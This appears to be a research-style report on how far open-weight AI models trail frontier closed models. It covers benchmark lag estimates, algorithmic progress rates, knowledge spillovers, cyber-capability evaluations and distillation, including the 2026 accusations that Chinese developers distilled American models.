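Small choices by the tester can shift a score as much as a new model release would. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, and found scores 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Differences in effort settings can also favour the follower. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi writes that Moonshot reported all of K3's results at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol use in similar tests. He put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

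Most testers give each model the same number of tokens, but the ranking might change if they gave each the same amount of money. At list prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Repeated attempts could make up for V4's unreliability, but they wouldn't get it past a step it can never manage.

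### Which closed model to count from

On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out on 23 July 2024. It was also the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Both figures can be correct because they measure the lag from different closed models.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama's release. Llama passed GPT-4's level and came close to the newest models in one jump, so the 16 months is how long open-weight developers took to match GPT-4, while the 71 days is how old Llama's own level was. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis gives a third estimate, of no lag. It rated Llama on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, because their scores (128 and 130) were too close to separate. With the same tolerance, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught GPT-4 after about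 14 months, two months before Llama, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

The frontier had hardly moved in between. In that edition of the index, GPT-4 led for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus overtook it by less than one point. When the leading models improve this slowly, a rival can close a gap of more than a year in a day by releasing one good model.

Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 is also less reliable than it seems. Applying his rule to Epoch AI's index would give 34 days. SemiAnalysis put the lag at 8.5 months because, on its reasoning tests, the January version of R1 scored 12 points below the first o1, and DeepSeek didn't close the gap until its May update.

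Raschka counts Kimi K3's 95-day lag from 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But scaling01 points out that a follower's score almost never exactly matches a leader's. Counting from the leading model that scored just above the follower makes the lag too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. Raschka counts from the one above, so his figures are more likely to be too short. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each group's releases and measure the gap between the lines, which assumes that each group progresses steadily.

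AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two comparisons. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a long attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier when it came out, so DeepSeek was further behind on this test than the range implies.

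All of these estimates measure the lag from models that developers had announced, most of which the public could use. If a leader has a better model that it hasn't announced, the real lag is longer.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The answer depends on the measure and also on the starting date.

Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from 3.5 months to 4, a change too small to be meaningful. The second estimate falls within the first one's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its averaging method between the two. The gap in index points rose from 7 to 8, and the intervals for those estimates overlap.

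The 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. The two sets of tests share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the gap really has widened. But open-weight developers had never been in a better position than in January 2025, so almost any trend that starts there will look like a decline.

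SemiAnalysis starts earlier and finds the opposite trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. The time roughly halved with each era, falling to 8.5 months for reasoning and 4.8 months for agents. This trend is based on three observations, and SemiAnalysis chose when each era began and which tests defined it.

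In cyber, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. This is the best evidence that the gap narrowed, because AISI used a consistent set of tasks. However, it compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind in October. That result doesn't support the idea that the lag kept shrinking, but it doesn't prove that the lag grew again either, because the tests differ.

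Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured how close rivals' ratings are to the leader's, rather than how long rivals take to catch up. They used LM Arena, which rates models by having people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. This is strong evidence that more companies now make models that people like nearly as much as the best one. It is weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, because voters may not notice the difference between two models that both answer an everyday question well.

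News coverage in November 2026 was just as divided. PYMNTS said the gap had narrowed again in the week Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Later in the month, Tom's Hardware predicted that the gap could reach nine months if limits on chips and distillation slowed Chinese developers.

Open-weight developers have clearly become faster at matching a given capability level since 2023, as no recent lag is close to the 16 months they took to match GPT-4. Estimates of the lag since early 2025 show no consistent trend. The frontier also advances more each month than it used to. It rose by about one point on Epoch AI's index in the year after GPT-4, and by more than 16 points between December 2024 and April 2026. "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now," thezvi wrote of Kimi K3. A rival can therefore be fewer months behind and still have as much capability left to match.

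### How far the leaders trail one another

The companies at the frontier overtake each other much faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. Epoch AI's scores show the top position passing between companies eight times from December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 held it, to April 2026:

| Date | New leader | Score | Model overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 145.1 | o1, after 98 days |
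| 16 Apr 2025 | o3, OpenAI | 147.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 22 days |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4, xAI | 147.4 | o3, after 84 days |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, OpenAI | 150.0 | Grok 4, after 29 days |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Google | 153.5 | GPT-5, after 103 days |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI | 154.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 23 days |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google | 156.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, after 14 days |
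| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI | 157.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 14 days |

Many of these margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the number of lead changes is approximate. Grok 4 led o3 by less than 0.2 points, and without that lead the count would be six. Still, no company in this period kept a clear lead for more than a few months.

These short intervals mostly reflect staggered release dates, not how quickly Google can copy OpenAI. Training alone takes longer than two weeks, so each company must have been well into developing its model before its rival's came out. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. With more frequent releases, the lead has more chances to change hands.

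Other large American companies were close behind on the same index. Meta's Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with 155.1 points, a level the frontier had passed between two and four months earlier. Anthropic never held the top position alone in these figures, and its Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was about two months behind. But SemiAnalysis says most experts date the era of agents from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because of its reliability, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. By December 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index outright.

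The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, allows a comparison on one demanding task. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the chain, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Both models appeared in April 2026, too close together for one to be a response to the other.

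Kimi K3, an open-weight model, followed in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the attack chain in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Four publicly released closed models had already done so by then. Measured from Mythos Preview's launch to K3's, an open-weight developer took about three months to produce a model that could complete the chain at all.

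K3 was much less reliable than the leaders, though. The two best closed models finished in six and seven of ten attempts. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, reached 11. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even the leaders' results show only that they can take over a small, poorly protected company's network. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

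## How much do published architectures and results help a follower?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meta build their models from much the same components as OpenAI and Google, and most of those components come from published papers. This helps explain why so many companies are within a year of the frontier. The papers don't close the remaining gap, because the leading companies use them too.

### What is public

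The most valuable published idea is the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers described in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, read text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A Transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves as its size and training data grow. OpenAI published an influential set in 2020 that overemphasized size. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 by showing that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. The mixture-of-experts architecture, also published, uses only part of the network for each fragment of text.

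Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute such ideas save. They trained small models with and without various changes, compared the compute each version needed to predict text equally well, and extrapolated to larger models. For mixture-of-experts, they relied on earlier studies.

| Published idea | Estimated saving in training compute |
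|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | About 77-fold at the scale of 2017, about 350-fold at the scale of 2023 |
| Corrected scaling laws | About 4-fold at the scale of 2023 |
| Mixture of experts | About 2-fold |
| Newer activation functions, normalisation and similar changes | Mostly under 2-fold each |

The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so the published design helps a developer more if it has a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for small training runs, all the innovations between 2012 and 2023 together reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than 100. An earlier estimate, based mostly on published results, was a factor of 22,000.

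Some published methods change what a model does, so their benefit is hard to express as a saving. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that the second network rates highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

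Open-weight developers have also made useful techniques public. Besides GRPO, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model has to remember about earlier text so that long documents fit in memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, calls such techniques very important but doesn't find a way to quantify them. The reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot also described a workable method for training reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, early reasoning models had an advantage on some science and mathematics tests equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute.

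### What developers keep to themselves

Leading developers rarely disclose their data mixtures, and data may account for much of their progress. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues this by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved ten-fold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Early developers trained on raw web pages, while later ones filter the text, generate more of it with other models, and pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

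Developers also buy or build training environments, which are practice tasks with software that checks the result. A rival can learn from a paper that reinforcement learning on coding tasks works, but it still needs thousands of good coding tasks.

Labs mostly keep their failed experiments private too, and DeepSeek was unusual in describing two of its own. This matters because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A follower who reads about a promising result in a small model has to pay to test whether it holds in a large one.

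A follower also has to do the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that such work can make training 20 times as efficient as a hasty first version, though its author claims no expertise in training models. Much of this work is specific to one company's hardware, so a rival with different chips could use only some of it even if it were public.

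### What knowing the direction saves

Suppose a laboratory has ten possible approaches to a problem. Exactly one works, all ten look equally promising, and the laboratory tests them one at a time. It is equally likely to succeed on any trial from the first to the tenth, so on average it needs

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 trials.

A follower who knows which approach worked needs one trial, and so saves 4.5.

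An incomplete hint can be almost as useful. If the leader's announcement narrows the ten approaches to three, the follower needs two trials on average and saves 3.5. OpenAI gave this kind of hint when it said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but didn't name the algorithm.

The example leaves out the value of knowing that success is possible. A pioneer can't be sure that any of its ten approaches works. If it starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that none does, then after five failures it should put the chance that one of the other five works at only one in three, and it might reasonably give up. A follower that has seen the leader succeed has much less reason to give up.

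In other ways the example exaggerates the saving. Researchers usually try their best ideas first. If one approach has a 50% chance of being right and the other nine are equally likely, a laboratory that tries the best one first needs only 3.5 trials on average. A laboratory with enough compute can also test all ten at once, in which case knowing the answer saves nine-tenths of the compute but no time.

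A real trial also takes more than one run. Even after choosing the right approach, a follower has to find data, settings and code that make it work on its own model, and can learn little about those from a leader's announcement.

### Followers still experiment

Public knowledge does not remove most of the search for followers. If it did, they would spend most of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and finds that final runs took a small share at all three. In 2024, OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its roughly $5 billion in R&D compute spending.

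This is good evidence that followers can't simply read the literature and start training. But experiments' share of the total doesn't show how much followers saved. A leader might spend $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run, while a follower building a smaller model spends $9 million and $1 million. Experiments would be 90% of spending for both, although the follower's cost a tenth as much. Some of MiniMax's and Z.ai's experiments presumably also test their own new ideas. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs and waits between runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

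### How fast the compute requirement falls

Another measure of what followers gain is how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

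Estimates for language models are higher and much less consistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3- to 60-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is about a 3-fold reduction per year. The estimate comes from measuring how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and fitting a scaling law in which the same parameters and data become more effective each year. It covers only pretraining, so it omits human feedback and reasoning.

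**About 6-fold.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. They left out models known to be distilled.

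*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), estimates how much less compute followers need each year to reach a given capability level. For each of several levels, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line to the falling requirement. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These estimates count anything that reduced the compute needed to train a later model, including distillation.

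The differences are large enough to matter. If a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used, these rates imply very different waits before that is enough:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Wait until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

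MIRI's method addresses the right question about followers, but it relies on only a few models at each capability level, so one model that used compute inefficiently can badly distort the result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. MIRI forecast a 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

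The 6-fold estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4-fold, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. The 3-fold estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Ho, a lead author of both studies, accepts that this is false and that correcting it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

The 3-fold and 6-fold estimates face a deeper objection. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then trained larger models without any new ideas, the usual methods would still have recorded algorithmic progress every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as conclusive evidence that the standard model is wrong. Epoch AI is more cautious, because Gundlach and his colleagues extrapolated from experiments about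 100,000 times smaller than the training runs in question. If the objection is right, a follower that keeps its training runs small will gain less from waiting than the table suggests.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In October, Tadepalli (2026) still found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates differed by an order of magnitude. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "several-fold a year".

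### Retraining GPT-2

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on compute to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using a program called nanochat. That is roughly a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how it might break down:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
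- 2.5-fold from using the hardware more efficiently
- 8-fold from better data

The estimates above measure the reduction in the number of calculations, which comes only from the algorithms and the data. Together these give a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than any of the central estimates for language models, though the breakdown is guesswork.

GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to larger models. It was already a Transformer, so the comparison misses the biggest single improvement. It was also small enough that techniques which help mainly at large scale would add little. At a larger scale, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same training compute, which implied a rate of improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year.

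Nanochat shows that good training data doesn't always stay private. Karpathy trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to.

### Staff and gossip

Unpublished knowledge often spreads when people change jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. People who move can't lawfully take code or data with them, but they remember what failed. In the earlier example, a new employee who knows that four of the ten approaches don't work cuts the average search from 5.5 trials to 3.5.

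Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in the summer of 2025. The following April, its Muse Spark model was two to four months behind the frontier. Meta also had enormous computing resources, so it is unclear how much the new staff contributed.

Informal talk is harder to document, but the rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models in two weeks at least shows that such news travels between organisations.

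Staff also move to the leading companies. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Gossip probably helps companies in the San Francisco Bay Area most, where several of the leaders are based.

Leaders can also learn from followers' papers. OpenAI can read everything DeepSeek publishes but keeps its own internal reports private. Now that leaders publish less, they may learn more from followers' papers than followers learn from theirs. Epoch AI points out that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a ten-fold difference in compute unchanged. It also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending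 by 10%. That figure gives little reason to think that borrowed ideas could make up for a ten-fold shortage of compute, although market value isn't the same as capability.

### Copying or parallel discovery

A rival may match a leader without having learned anything from it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, 179 of which involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. Merton also thought that many discoveries that seemed to have one discoverer would have had more if other researchers had not abandoned their work when they saw the result in print. If AI laboratories also make the same discoveries independently, outsiders will mistake some of this parallel work for copying, because the slower laboratory finishes after the announcement.

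In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July, too close together for either to have copied the other's system.

The timing is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than it looks. The contest took place on 15 and 16 July, so neither company could have reported a result earlier, and one might have had the capability months before the other. The two projects also weren't fully independent. OpenAI had shown ten months earlier that reinforcement learning could greatly improve mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek had published a working method in January. Google DeepMind had already reached the silver-medal standard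 in 2024 with systems that relied mainly on proofs in a formal computer language. The two companies probably took the last steps separately, following a direction that was already public. If so, hiding the details of those steps would have done little to keep either company behind.

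## How much of the catching up comes from training on a rival's outputs?

Even when a leader publishes nothing, a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. This probably lets the follower reach broad ability with several times less compute. The reduction is much larger if the follower only wants a narrow skill, such as contest mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic and the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale without permission.

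### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Developers first used distillation to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher" network. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

Suppose a language model has to continue "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher model gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Ordinary training text contains only "Canberra". The full set of probabilities also shows that Sydney is the most likely mistake and that almost every other word has a probability close to zero.

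Very small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them with a "temperature", T. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for option i, the softened probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2 the three cities get 69%, 21% and 10%. The student then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−ln q_c)

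Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student, q_c is the student's ordinary probability for the correct answer, and w sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature T shrinks this part's gradients by a factor of about T², so it is multiplied by T² to compensate. Putting most of the weight on the first part generally gave the best results.

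On a test of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained without the teacher and 74 when trained to match the teacher's outputs. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one parameter that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

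### What a rival sees

A rival usually gets only the text, so it can't calculate the first part of that loss. It trains its model to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time:

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is token number t of the answer. This is ordinary training on examples, with a machine's answers in place of a person's. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" is strictly the wrong word for it, though most people now use it that way.

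A rival can in principle still learn the teacher's probabilities from its text alone, but it needs far more answers to do so. If the teacher were asked for Australia's capital 100 times, about 90 answers would say Canberra, 8 Sydney and 2 Melbourne. Averaged over enough answers, the loss from training on text equals the loss from matching the teacher's probabilities at T = 1.

### DeepSeek's six students

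The best public evidence of what text alone can teach comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. It trained them on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. About three-quarters of the examples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct answers.

The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch AI says in a note that they learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes training them on text. An outsider who could read R1's full chains of thought could therefore have done much the same. These are the scores of the four Qwen students, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison:

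| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

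The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored well below it on GPQA's science questions. A small model can apparently learn a method for working through problems without having room for the knowledge the science questions require. The mathematics scores of the two smallest students also somewhat overstate what small models gain from training on another model's outputs, because DeepSeek built both from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

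DeepSeek then trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. That version scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the distilled one. For a developer with a small model, training on a stronger model's solutions worked better than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

The data is cheap too. At R1's launch price, 4.3 billion output tokens would have cost about $9,400. At o1's price they would have cost about $260,000, although OpenAI's customers couldn't see o1's full reasoning. A real project would cost more, since it would also pay for wrong answers that it then discarded.

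### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI estimated that without distillation, the Qwen models would have needed several times as much pretraining to reach the same scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Because these figures differ so much, Epoch AI distrusts both as a guide to general ability.

Evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats the six-fold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Even that limit may be too high, because Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, whereas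 the paper claims only that it came closer to them.

OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, are another rough guide. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But some benchmarks show a much wider gap between the two, and OpenAI can use its own models' full output probabilities, which a rival can't.

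Epoch AI guesses from this evidence, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. That reduction would narrow the gap, but not close it, for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year. At that rate, a three-fold saving in compute is roughly equivalent to waiting six months. His range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year gives 3 to 19 months. Distillation could therefore explain a good part of why the best open-weight models are only months behind. But this assumes that limited compute holds the follower back, and some of the yearly fall in required compute may itself come from distillation.

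Training on a rival's outputs explains much less about how DeepSeek matched o1. OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning, and R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples. DeepSeek acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such answers on purpose. Those answers may have improved the base model, but they didn't show how o1 reasoned.

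### Where imitation stops working

A small model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model loses some of the teacher's breadth. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities, and notes that OpenAI's mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that distillation between pretraining and fine-tuning also helps reasoning more than recall. A follower that wants a broad model therefore still has to pretrain a large one. Because a follower chooses which of the teacher's answers to collect, its model can easily end up looking better on popular benchmarks than in other work.

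Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, says that reasoning across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A student model trained only on successful solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This matters most for agents, since an early error in a long task can spoil everything after it. Followers will probably still have to build practice environments and pay for this training, as Epoch AI also concludes.

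A student can nevertheless outperform its teacher. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier work in which students matched or outperformed teachers of the same size. A student can also do better with several teachers than with one. Hinton and colleagues averaged ten speech-recognition models and distilled the average into a single model the same size as each of the ten. It classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for a model of the same design trained without a teacher. The ten models together did slightly better, at 61.1%.

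DeepSeek's training records contain a more relevant case. Partway through developing R1, the company collected answers from an intermediate version, threw out the wrong ones, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest, along with other data. The intermediate version scored 74.0% on AIME and the new model scored 78.1%. Filtering probably explains much of this gain, because it removed the intermediate version's wrong answers from the training data. On other tests, the new model scored about a point higher in programming, but half a point lower on MATH and three points lower on factual recall.

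Imitation can take a follower slightly past the model it copies, especially if the follower adds its own reinforcement learning, but the follower can't start copying the leader's next model until that model is available.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lambert suggested that an exchange might contain around 10,000 tokens, which would put the total at roughly 160 billion tokens, compared with the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek's student models needed.

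| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Epoch AI used a slightly lower count and put MiniMax's total at 100 billion tokens. Lambert thought that much data could "meaningfully improve a models' post-training" (the stages after pretraining), and Epoch AI agreed.

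DeepSeek allegedly had far fewer exchanges with Claude, about 150,000, which is roughly a third of what its own student models needed. Some of the exchanges used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, but even if all of them were grades, they would cover only about 3% of the answers that R1-Zero produced in training. Claude may have helped DeepSeek with particular problems, but these figures make it hard to see Claude as the main source of DeepSeek's progress.

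Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's activity against its published product plans. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, a follower can begin learning from a leader's model almost as soon as customers can use it.

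Anthropic summarised this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check it. It competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argued that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement of how much any of their models had improved.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as normal. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute within a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models.

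The second major accusation came on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that he said he objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale, but not to legitimate distillation. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded".

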